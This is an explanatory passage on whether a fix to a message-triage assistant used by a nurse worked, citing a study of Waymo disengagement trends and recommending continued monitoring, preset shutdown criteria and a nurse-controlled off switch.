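A quiet month after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. If the nurse reports six surprises in one month and two in the next, from the same number of messages, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. Pan and colleagues had the same difficulty with Waymo's test cars, which seemed to drop out of self-driving mode about 2% less often per mile each month. But the monthly counts varied more than a simple model of chance allows, and after they corrected for this, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that the honest response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

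The managers should also decide in advance which failures would make them switch the assistant off, such as one patient seriously harmed by a wrong mark, or three urgent messages of the same kind dropped in a month. The nurse should be able to switch off the "routine" mark herself, because another 300 messages will arrive before the managers can meet.
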